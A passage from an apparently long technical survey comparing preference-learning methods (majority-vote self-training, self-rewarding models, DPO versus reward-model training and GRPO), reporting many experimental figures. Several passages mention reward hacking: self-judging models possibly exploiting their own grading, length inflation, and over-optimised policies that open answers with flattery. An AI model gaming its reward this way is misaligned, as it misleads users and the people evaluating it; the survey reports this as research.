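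Now suppose the policy misreads "2.5 hours", so that 86.4 gets five votes, 72 gets two and 75 gets one. The chosen answer, 86.4, and the rejected answer, 75, are then both wrong, and the likelihood term trains the policy to write 86.4. It would be worse if 72 had one vote and 75 had two, because the correct answer, 72, would be rejected.

ScPO also has a language model write new problems modelled on existing ones. These need no answer key. The vote threshold removes problems on which the policy reaches no clear majority, and these should include many that have no answer. The trained policy then samples solutions for the next round.

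### Votes, a reward model and gold labels

Prasad and colleagues compared three sources of labels for Llama-3 8B Base, a model without instruction tuning, and repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1 8B Base. All the runs used DPO with the likelihood term. One took its labels from majority votes, one from the public reward model ArmoRM, and one from the answer key. After two rounds, accuracy with greedy decoding (always picking the most probable next token) was:

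| Source of the labels | GSM8K, Llama-3 | MATH, Llama-3 | GSM8K, Llama-3.1 | MATH, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.17 | 14.46 | 43.14 | 15.70 |
| Reward model | 50.11 | 18.08 | 60.04 | 20.74 |
| Majority vote | 63.91 | 19.72 | 64.22 | 23.20 |
| Answer key | 64.29 | 20.32 | 65.50 | 22.86 |

For Llama-3, training on labels from the model's votes produced about 98% of the gain from gold labels on GSM8K (22.74 points out of 23.12) and 90% on MATH (5.26 out of 5.86). For Llama-3.1, the shares were 94% on GSM8K and 105% on MATH. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH, so none of the four gaps between votes and gold labels is clearly different from zero.

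These shares don't measure label quality alone, because the vote runs also used weighting and generated problems. The most direct comparison is the first round on GSM8K with every weight set to 1 and no generated problems, where votes reached 58.53% and gold labels 61.41%, a share of 86%. Weighting raised the vote run to 61.03%, which closed most of the gap. In the first round on MATH, votes fell further short of gold labels in relative terms. They reached 17.36% with weighting and 15.92% without it, compared with 18.64% for gold labels, even though the vote runs also trained on generated problems.

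The vote runs also relied on some gold labels, because Prasad and colleagues used about 800 labelled problems from each dataset to choose the threshold and the checkpoint to keep.

The gold run also made weaker use of the answer key than RLVR would have, because it trained on pairs collected once per round instead of checking new answers throughout training. The comparison therefore shows that votes can replace gold labels in this offline procedure, but not that they match a verifier in reinforcement learning. The scores are also low by current standards, and on MATH they are about a third of Qwen 2.5 3B's. Part of the gain on GSM8K may come from the base model learning to finish its working and present an answer, which even fairly poor labels could teach.

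Gold labels keep more of their advantage over votes when the trained models also vote at test time. With eight samples per question, the Llama-3 policy scored 24.58% on MATH after training on votes and 26.88% after training on gold labels, so votes gave 74% of the improvement that gold labels gave. Wilson and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning reaches higher final majority-vote accuracy with gold rewards than with majority votes as rewards.

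The reward model did worse than votes after two rounds, although its developers had trained it on the training splits of both datasets. Prasad and colleagues found that it more often preferred a wrong answer to a correct one, while votes produced more ties, which have no effect on training. The comparison somewhat favours votes, though, because the vote runs dropped or down-weighted doubtful pairs while the reward-model runs gave every pair full weight. The reward model might have done better if pairs with close scores had been filtered out. Even without filtering, it was slightly ahead of votes after the first round on MATH, at 18.06%.

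The training procedure also mattered. After two rounds of supervised fine-tuning on solutions that reached the majority answer, without any rejected solutions, Llama-3 scored 56.71% on GSM8K and 16.96% on MATH, which is 7.2 and 2.8 points below ScPO.

Votes can also supplement gold labels. A run that used gold labels for the original problems and votes for generated ones reached 66.64% on GSM8K, 2.35 points above a run with gold labels alone. On MATH, the advantage after two rounds was only 0.16 points.

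### How large a majority is enough

A higher threshold gives cleaner pairs but fewer of them. Prasad and colleagues varied the threshold in the first round on MATH and used the answer key to check the pairs. The accuracy margin is the share of chosen answers that are correct minus the share of rejected answers that are correct.

| Votes required | Accuracy margin | Pairs | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
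| 10% | 18% | 6,700 | 15.44 |
| 30% | 44% | 2,400 | 16.34 |
| 50% | 57% | 1,800 | 17.36 |
| 70% | 68% | 700 | 14.76 |

With eight samples, a 10% threshold excludes nothing, because a single vote passes it. Accuracy rose as the threshold increased to 50%, even though this removed nearly three quarters of the pairs. At 70%, the pairs were cleanest, but accuracy barely improved on the starting score of 14.46%. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the 700 remaining pairs were too few and not varied enough. A strict threshold also keeps mainly problems that the policy already solves reliably, so the policy may have had little left to learn from them.

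The right threshold depends on how likely wrong answers are to match. In ZebraLogic's puzzles, the solver uses clues to complete a table showing who lives in which house and what each person drinks, owns and so on. With five houses and five features there are about 25 billion possible tables, so two samples are very unlikely to match by chance. In the first round, ScPO accepted tables that appeared only twice among 16 samples. The rank correlation between vote counts and correctness was 0.92 on ZebraLogic, higher than on the maths sets GSM8K (0.80) and MATH (0.68).

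Llama-3 8B Instruct solved 11.6% of the ZebraLogic puzzles before training, 17.0% after one round of ScPO and 18.1% after two, slightly more than the 17.2% of Llama-3 70B Instruct. Training on labels from the reward model ArmoRM instead gave 11.3%, probably because ArmoRM had not been trained on puzzles of this kind. Roughly three quarters of ScPO's improvement came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%, with no gain in the second round. ZebraLogic has no separate training set, so ScPO trained the model on the test puzzles themselves, without their solutions. The results therefore show that a model can improve on a known set of unsolved puzzles, but are weaker evidence that it would improve on new ones.

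### Why later rounds add little

A third round of ScPO raised Llama-3's accuracy only from 63.91% to 64.21% on GSM8K and from 19.72% to 19.76% on MATH. Voting helps a policy most when the majority answer is correct much more often than a single attempt, and training narrows this difference. On GSM8K, eight-sample voting beat greedy decoding by 10.5 points after the first round, 7.2 after the second and 6.6 after the third. Greedy accuracy rose over these rounds, while accuracy with voting fell slightly from 71.49% to 70.81%.

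The samples also agree more often after each round, which leaves fewer answers to reject. Prasad and colleagues had to draw eight extra samples at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random, to find rejected solutions. Preference training also reduces the variety of a model's answers, so agreement can increase without accuracy increasing. The same vote share may therefore be weaker evidence of a correct answer in the third round than in the first.

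New problems may delay the plateau. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1 8B on majority votes for five rounds, with a new set of problems in each. MATH accuracy rose in every round, from 55.0% to 57.8%. Mathstral-7B, trained on the same problems in each round, peaked at 68.6% in the second round and fell to 68.2% in the third. Because the models also differed, the comparison only suggests that new problems help.

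### Voting on what programs do

*Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) points out that majority voting needs answers that a script can extract and standardise. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so Jiao and colleagues compare the programs' outputs instead. A separate language model, GPT-4o or Mistral Large, writes test inputs for a programming problem. The policy writes several candidate programs, and each program runs on every input. The most frequent output for an input becomes the expected output of that test.

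If a sorting problem has the test input 3, 1, 2 and most programs return 1, 2, 3, then 1, 2, 3 becomes the expected output. A program can serve as the chosen answer if it passes enough of the tests, and the rejected one must pass clearly fewer. Requiring the chosen program to pass every test would be too strict, because only 62.7% of the policy's tests agreed with a known correct program. If errors were independent, about 1% of ten-test suites would contain no mistakes.

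The policy was DeepSeek-Coder-7B-v1.5, already fine-tuned on GPT-4o solutions that passed the true tests. Jiao and colleagues then trained it with DPO on whole and partial programs, using the same problems for each source of tests:

| Tests used to build the pairs | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned start) | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| True tests, about 5 per problem | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| Self-made tests, about 10 per problem | 17.4 | 23.4 |
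| Self-made tests, cut to the number of true tests | 14.8 | 21.1 |

The self-made tests did slightly better than the true ones, but only because there were more of them. When there were no more self-made tests per problem than true ones, training made the policy worse. Individually, the self-made tests are much weaker, but a larger number probably compensates by catching programs that pass a few tests by luck. The share of the gold-label gain that self-made tests recovered would mean little here, because gold labels added 1.5 points on APPS and nothing on LiveCodeBench.

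Adding more problems over two further rounds raised the scores to 19.1% and 24.3%. The method still depends on another model to write the inputs, so it isn't pure self-training. However, writing an input is much easier than working out the correct output.

### Majority votes against gold labels in training a judge

Agreement can also supply training data for a judge, a model that compares two answers. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to judge answers to questions about images. For questions with short answers, the model answered 16 times. If at least five answers matched, the most common answer was labelled better than a randomly chosen different answer. For captions and other long answers, the model deliberately added mistakes to a description, such as a wrong colour or number, and the altered version was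 labelled worse than the original.

The judge then compared each pair in both orders and wrote out its reasoning. Lin and colleagues kept the reasoning only if it led to the expected verdict both times, and fine-tuned the judge on what they kept. This method uses supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO, and it produces a judge rather than a better policy. Four rounds raised the judge's accuracy from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench and from 49.9% to 53.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, two tests of such judges.

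For questions with short answers, Lin and colleagues also built pairs from the datasets' answer keys. Judges trained on majority-vote pairs outperformed judges trained on answer-key pairs by an average of 8.6% on the reasoning part of VL-RewardBench and 9.5% on visual question answering in the other test. The judge reached the expected verdict on more of the majority-vote pairs, so those runs had more training data. When the researchers cut the data to the same size, the majority-vote judges still did better, but by a smaller margin.

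They suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for a bad reason, such as its style, so a correct label doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. This is plausible, but it also applies to majority-vote pairs, so it doesn't explain why those did better. The gold run may have been weak. Training on votes raised the reasoning score from 54.9% to 59.6%, a relative gain of 8.6%. A lead of that size over gold labels suggests the gold labels brought little or no improvement on that part of the test. The result is evidence that filtering can make gold labels less useful than votes in this pipeline, but it doesn't show that votes are more accurate.

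### Models that score their own answers

Counting votes doesn't work for the note to the colleague, because eight drafts will be eight different texts. *Semantic Voting* (2025) extends voting to such open-ended tasks by giving each answer a voting score and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. It justifies using DPO by citing Chowdhury and colleagues' proof of robustness to wrong labels, but that proof applies to their corrected loss, and *Semantic Voting* uses the standard DPO loss.

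The policy can also grade its own drafts. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt. Using a grading prompt, it scored each answer three times out of five, with one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for DPO. The trained model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

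Two rounds of DPO raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the new training data contained no grading examples. The wording of the grading prompt affected this agreement far more than the training did. With a different five-point prompt, an earlier version of the model agreed with people on 26.6% of pairs instead of 65.1%.

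No run used human labels on the same answers, so these results can't show how much of the gain from human labels the model's own labels would recover. The loop also wasn't entirely self-contained, because a separate chat model wrote the new prompts and Claude 2 helped decide when to stop training.

### Labels from the implicit reward

A DPO-trained policy can label answers without a grading prompt because its implicit reward scores them. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) first trained a Mistral-7B model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, 3.3% of the dataset. The model then wrote two answers to each of thousands of new prompts. The researchers labelled as preferred the answer whose probability had risen more relative to the model before any preference training. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO and used the resulting policy in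 the next round, for three rounds in total.

They also softened the labels for the 10% of pairs on which the policy was least confident, giving the reversed label a weight of 10% in the loss, as conservative DPO does. They judged confidence by extrapolating from the reference model through the current policy. This extrapolation approximates a policy that has moved further in the same direction.

On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, the win rates against GPT-4 were:

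| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.58 |
| DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs | 9.03 |
| DPO on the whole labelled dataset | 11.75 |
| Three rounds, labels from the model prompted as a judge | 9.28 |
| Three rounds, labels from the reward model PairRM | 11.87 |
| Three rounds, labels from the implicit reward | 15.39 |

The comparison does not show that self-made labels are better than the originals, because DPO on the whole dataset used fixed answers from other models, while the implicit-reward run sampled fresh answers in every round. UltraFeedback's labels also come from a language model, although Kim and colleagues call them ground truth.

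The comparison with PairRM is closer. In one test, Kim and colleagues started from the same first-round policy, which scored 10.57%, and changed only the source of the labels. The implicit reward raised the score to 15.08%, while PairRM raised it to 13.57%. They attribute the difference to the policy's answers moving away from the data a fixed reward model was trained on. Afzali and colleagues gave the same explanation for the failure of their fixed labeller in online training. When the policy is its own labeller, the labeller changes along with the answers. The advantage is uncertain, though, because the score after two rounds ranged from 13.77% to 16.38% across three different samples of 2,000 labels, and the final PairRM model was slightly ahead on MT-Bench, another chat test.

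The same test included labels based only on how likely the current policy was to write each answer, without comparison to an earlier model. These raised the score least, to 12.83%. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses this quantity, an answer's log-probability under the current policy, as the self-reward in its theoretical analysis. Training on this reward reinforces whatever the policy already tends to write. The implicit reward instead measures what preference training has changed, so it extends the preferences in the 2,000 labels to new prompts.

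### Where self-judgement fails

Self-judgement is weakest on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. On AlpacaEval, Yuan and colleagues found improvements in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds of DPO. They note that their training prompts contained little mathematics, so poor grading may not be the only cause. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MT-Bench, with almost no gain in coding and a decline in mathematics.

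A model that grades a solution has to detect mistakes it could have made itself, while voting only requires that its mistakes differ between attempts. If the policy misreads "2.5 hours" in one of eight attempts, the vote will correct it, but the policy may well repeat the misreading when it grades that attempt. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics, and it has the model judge individual steps instead of whole solutions.

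Self-judgement can also amplify a preference for longer answers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the model's average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, DPO on the original 2,000 labels doubled the average length from 901 to 1,802 characters, and two rounds of self-labelling raised it to 2,749. A length penalty during labelling reduced this to 2,448, but the length-corrected win rate also fell, from 16.23% to 14.46%. The longer answers may contain more useful detail, or the judges may still favour length despite the correction. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether their model learned to exploit its own grading.

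*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists a preference for similar models among the known biases of language-model judges. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes and judges the answers, so nothing in the loop corrects a tendency that affects both its writing and its judging. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving gives less and less useful feedback and encourages reward hacking. The paper describes a remedy called meta-rewarding, in which the same model also grades its own judgments and trains on those grades.

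Training on self-made comparisons may also fail to improve qualities that the comparisons don't cover. The image judge's accuracy on safety questions rose only from 31.7% to 32.9% over four rounds. Lin and colleagues had not asked the model to write biased or toxic answers, so none of its training pairs were designed to show the difference between a safe answer and a harmful one.

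## Comparison with training on a reward model

RLHF, or two-stage training, fits a reward model to preference pairs and then uses it to train the policy, while DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that the extra step can lose information from the pairs but cannot add any, because everything the reward model learns about preferences comes from them. If the step helps anyway, the reason must be how imperfect models learn from limited data.

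### When the two methods share an optimum

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) score a policy by the objective behind both methods, average reward minus the KL penalty, using the true reward $r^*$ rather than a learned one. Both methods reach the highest possible score when four conditions hold. First, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward $r^*$. Second, the reward model can represent $r^*$, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt. Third, the policy can represent the best policy $\pi^*$. Fourth, training finds the exact optimum of each loss, on unlimited pairs that cover every answer the reference model might write.

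Swamy and colleagues prove that preference optimisation and training on a reward model can have the same set of best policies, even without unlimited pairs or full coverage. This holds if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express exactly the same functions, the policy can represent the solution, and optimisation is exact. A shortage of data therefore doesn't make the methods differ by itself, but it matters because many reward functions fit a small dataset equally well, and the two methods may favour different ones.

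### A policy that cannot fit every preference

Suppose a policy can write a neutral, a warm or a gushing version of the note to the colleague, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −2 respectively. The reference model writes each a third of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The policy has a single setting, $\theta$, which controls how emotional its drafts are. Compared with the neutral draft, the warm draft is $e^\theta$ times as likely and the gushing draft $e^{2\theta}$ times as likely, so no value of $\theta$ makes the warm draft the most likely of the three.

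Now suppose that 90% of the pairs compare the warm draft with the neutral one, and the rest are split evenly between the other two comparisons. With unlimited pairs, a reward model learns all three rewards, and the best available policy has $\theta \approx -0.6$. DPO instead looks for the value of $\theta$ that best predicts the labels. Most of them favour the more emotional draft, so it settles at $\theta \approx 0.53$:

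| | Neutral | Warm | Gushing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.33 |
| Two-stage training | 54% | 30% | 16% | −0.03 |
| DPO | 18% | 30% | 52% | −0.73 |

DPO makes this policy worse than the reference model, even though the labels are plentiful and follow the true preferences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that this happens because the DPO fit weights each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, DPO would settle at about −0.74, close to the two-stage result.

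Shi and colleagues prove that two-stage training is never worse than DPO when only the policy is limited. DPO can still do worse if it samples fresh pairs during training, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective closer to that of two-stage training.

### A reward model that is too simple

The advantage reverses if only the reward model is limited. Suppose the reward model in the example can score only how emotional a draft is, while the policy can set the probability of each draft separately. The reward model then learns to score emotional drafts higher, and two-stage training produces the policy in the table's last row. DPO fits all the preferences, and its policy writes the warm draft 71% of the time. If both models have the same limitation, both methods produce the policy in the last row. Shi and colleagues prove this equality in general, and that online DPO can do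 better than either method in this case.

In practice, the policy is more likely to be limited than the reward model, according to Shi and colleagues. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas the policy's implicit reward has to be right at every token, which means anticipating how the rest of the answer will probably go. This may be why OpenAI's InstructGPT could pair a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

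Experiments on these cases compared two-stage training with online DPO, using GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and prompts about safety. Two-stage training did better when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when most of the reward model was frozen. The first result is less informative than it looks, because two-stage training was optimising against the same model that served as the ground truth, whereas real reward models are never perfect.

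### Too few pairs

Shi and colleagues analyse learning from limited data, using two-token answers whose reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can take advantage of this, so its squared error falls like $k\log d/n$ with $n$ pairs. DPO's implicit reward for the first token also has to reflect what the second token is likely to be, which can involve all $d$ features, so its error falls only like $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k\log d$ is about 69 and $d$ is 1,000.

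This theorem has little bearing on ordinary reward-model training. The smaller error requires an estimator that limits how many features it uses, and such an estimator is usually impractical to compute. A practical alternative guarantees an error of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO cannot beat $d/n$ applies only once the number of pairs $n$ is of the order of $d^2$, and with that many pairs the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's.

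Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, either as a reward model or with DPO. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model ranked answers better than the DPO model did. Swamy and colleagues also reduced the preference data, but measured the trained policies. The advantage of using a reward model stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points, so scarce data alone doesn't explain that advantage.

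### Answers that the pairs do not cover

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The training data is a single pair, with A preferred to B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that writes A 10% of the time, C 90% of the time and never B fits the pair perfectly. Training on a reward model with a KL penalty can't produce this policy, because the penalty is infinite for a policy that writes an answer the reference model never writes.

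Real reference models give almost any text some probability, which weakens the argument. If the reference model wrote C once in a thousand attempts, a reward model could fit the pair and still score C far too high, and the policy would then move towards C as well. In practice, the difference is that two-stage training applies a KL penalty whenever the policy writes C, while nothing in the DPO loss responds to C.

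In a toy test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, both DPO and the reward model overrated some answers that were missing from the preference pairs. DPO made such answers more likely, in one case raising the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept them unlikely because the KL penalty offset the reward model's errors.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs labelled for helpfulness and safety. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the dataset, which made its answers more like those in the pairs, raised DPO's figure to 71.8% and left PPO's almost unchanged. Dropping pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised DPO's figure to 95.8%, though dropping the pairs with two safe answers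 made the model less helpful.

### The 2024 comparisons

Two studies from 2024 compared DPO with PPO on Llama 2 models. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tülu 2 13B and used five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO. The PPO runs used a 13-billion-parameter reward model fitted to the same pairs and took their prompts from the same dataset, but the policy wrote new answers. The starting model averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks.

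| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, since DPO's scores varied by 6.3 points across datasets. PPO's largest gain over DPO was in coding (2.9 points), but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Its average gain of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO on average.

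Xu and colleagues reported a clearer advantage for PPO on HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B. A separate reward model scored the DPO policy's answers at 0.611 and the PPO policy's at 0.718. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42%, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

A hybrid that kept the DPO loss but trained on fresh answers labelled by a reward model scored 0.678, closing nearly two thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO. Most of PPO's lead on this dataset therefore seems to come from the reward model and the fresh answers together, rather than from the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

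### A later test with one optimiser

Swamy and colleagues removed the difference in algorithm by using the DPO loss for both methods. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline run used the original human preference pairs. For the online run, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The policy then generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries formed a new pair.

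GPT-4o judged the online run clearly better, and a second pass over the original pairs didn't make up the difference. Online training even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, although nobody had supplied new preferences. The result held across three random seeds, but it comes from one task and models that are small by current standards.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for this advantage. If extra samples made optimisation easier, more prompts should have raised the win rate, but nearly tripling the training data barely changed it. Training on a narrower set of pairs didn't remove the advantage either.

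"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" favours the explanation that training on a reward model can outperform DPO because a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. The reward model therefore has a simpler function to learn than the policy does. Optimising against that function restricts the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

This explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is no easier than writing, and it did in two tests. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and online training added about one point at most. In the second, which scored summaries by their overlap with a human-written one, online training added nothing. A reward model would have to learn the human summary to give that score, and a policy that had learned it could write it out.

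### Why an implicit reward ranks answers less well

Swamy and colleagues also found that the separate reward model ranked held-out pairs more accurately than the implicit reward of a DPO policy. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked why this happens when the two models are almost identical and can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss. The separate reward model computes its score from the network's hidden state after processing the whole answer, while the implicit reward sums the tokens' log-probability ratios.

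Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, contrary to one proposed explanation. The policy can score correct answers higher than wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may still need about 45 million attempts.

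They confirmed this on the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where writing a valid route is much harder than checking one. A Pythia-1B model trained with DPO ranked valid routes above invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the DPO model couldn't write a single valid route. This is evidence against the view that implicit rewards are inaccurate because writing is difficult. The experiment didn't compare policies, so it doesn't rule out Swamy and colleagues' account of why the trained policies differ.

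Razin and colleagues attribute the weaker generalisation of implicit rewards to their reliance on exact wording. Training a separate reward model on one answer also changes its scores for answers with similar hidden states, which often have similar meanings. An implicit reward depends more on particular tokens, so raising it for "I'm sorry your project was cancelled" may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

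In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on UltraFeedback, separate reward models usually did better than implicit rewards on paraphrased or translated answers, but implicit rewards did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. A policy that labels its own answers with its implicit reward, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, may therefore be less reliable when the wording of the answers changes than when the subject does.

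### Over-optimisation

Training too hard on an imperfect reward can make a policy worse while its reward keeps rising. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers open with flattery, and the reward model scores these answers 1 point too high. All else being equal, the best policy under this reward model multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{1/\beta}$, so about 7% of its answers open with flattery when $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99% do when $\beta = 0.1$.

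Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation by using a fixed reward model in place of human annotators. They trained a second reward model on the first model's labels and optimised against the second. Raising the second model's score too far lowered the first model's score. The way the first model's score changed depended on the optimisation method and varied smoothly with the size of the second model.

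DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Xu and colleagues prove that, under exact optimisation, any policy that PPO reaches by exploiting a reward model also minimises the DPO loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation with three preference losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so IPO's bounded margin was not enough to prevent it. DPO therefore needs an outside check on when to stop training, as PPO does.

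### Random label errors under both methods

Fitting a reward model averages out random errors. Suppose one answer's reward is 2 points higher than another's, so people prefer it 88% of the time. If 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, the higher-reward answer wins only 65% of the comparisons. The fitted difference shrinks from 2 to about 0.63, but the order stays correct. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found this pattern in reward models trained on four datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, their accuracy held up fairly well, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5.

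In theory, DPO averages out the same errors as training a reward model does, because it minimises the same loss. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) show in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* that, if the models are linear, learning from corrupted labels reduces to estimating a logistic regression for both methods.

DPO nevertheless performs considerably worse in practice when some preference labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared policies trained on UltraFeedback with randomly flipped labels against a DPO policy trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean no loss. DPO scored 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5% with 30%. A version that gives suspect pairs less weight scored between 53.4% and 55.1% when trained on the flipped labels, so the damage was avoidable without a reward model.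 However, the judge was a reward model, which may reflect some of the same preferences as the training data.

One of these studies measures how well a reward model ranks answers and the other measures how good a policy's answers are, so they don't show that reward models tolerate errors better. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) allows a closer comparison because it measures how well the implicit reward ranks answers. This ranking accuracy fell quickly for DPO and SimPO as the share of flipped labels rose. A separate reward model may therefore average out errors better, perhaps because it depends less on exact wording, but in that study the chance of a flip varied with the pair instead of being uniform.

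A reward model that ranks responses more accurately also doesn't guarantee a better policy. When Ivison and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter reward model on more varied data, its score on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy, rose from 61.0 to 79.8. The policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 of the policy trained with the original reward model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's average only to 62.8, although accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%.

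### Systematic label errors under both methods

Averaging doesn't remove an error that many labels share. If a weak labeller prefers long answers, the reward model learns to reward length on every prompt, including those whose labels were correct. The policy can then earn more reward by writing longer answers than any in the data. Offline DPO never scores new answers, but it can still exaggerate what distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with DPO to prefer three headings over two produced 81 headings.

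The clearest sign that repeated scoring makes matters worse comes from Afzali and colleagues. Their weak labeller, in effect a small reward model, worked well on fixed pairs but failed when it had to label the policy's new answers.

A search found no experiment that varies label quality under both methods while keeping the pairs and the policy the same. For random errors, the sentiment experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues is the closest. In that experiment, DPO ended with a higher reward (0.88) than PPO on a reward model fitted to the same flipped labels (0.78), and it stayed ahead when both used the correction for flipped labels. The reward model gave no extra protection, but the experiment covered only one small task at one error rate.

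Ivison and colleagues' five datasets offer indirect evidence on realistic labels. The datasets rank in the same order under DPO and PPO, and PPO's lead is as large on the best dataset as on the worst. If a reward model compensated for poor preferences, PPO's lead should have been largest on the worst data. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

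## Comparison with verifier-based training when the labels are the same

When DPO and GRPO start from the same model and use the same problems and verifier for their labels, any difference in their results comes from the training procedure.

### How often the answers are refreshed

Lanchantin and colleagues ran this comparison at Meta in 2025 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection of school and competition mathematics, and a program compared each final answer with the reference answer. For DPO, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. GRPO used all eight answers in each group.

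They also varied how often DPO received new answers. Between the offline and the online run were two semi-online runs, in which a copy of the policy wrote the answers and the researchers updated this copy every 10 or every 100 training steps. Accuracy in per cent, with standard errors in brackets, was:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
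| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, 59% of GRPO's 10.7, and about half of GRPO's gain on the other two tests. Refreshing the answers every 100 steps (semi-online DPO) was enough to close the gap. ScPO's gold-label run, which collected new pairs once per round, falls between the offline and semi-online runs.

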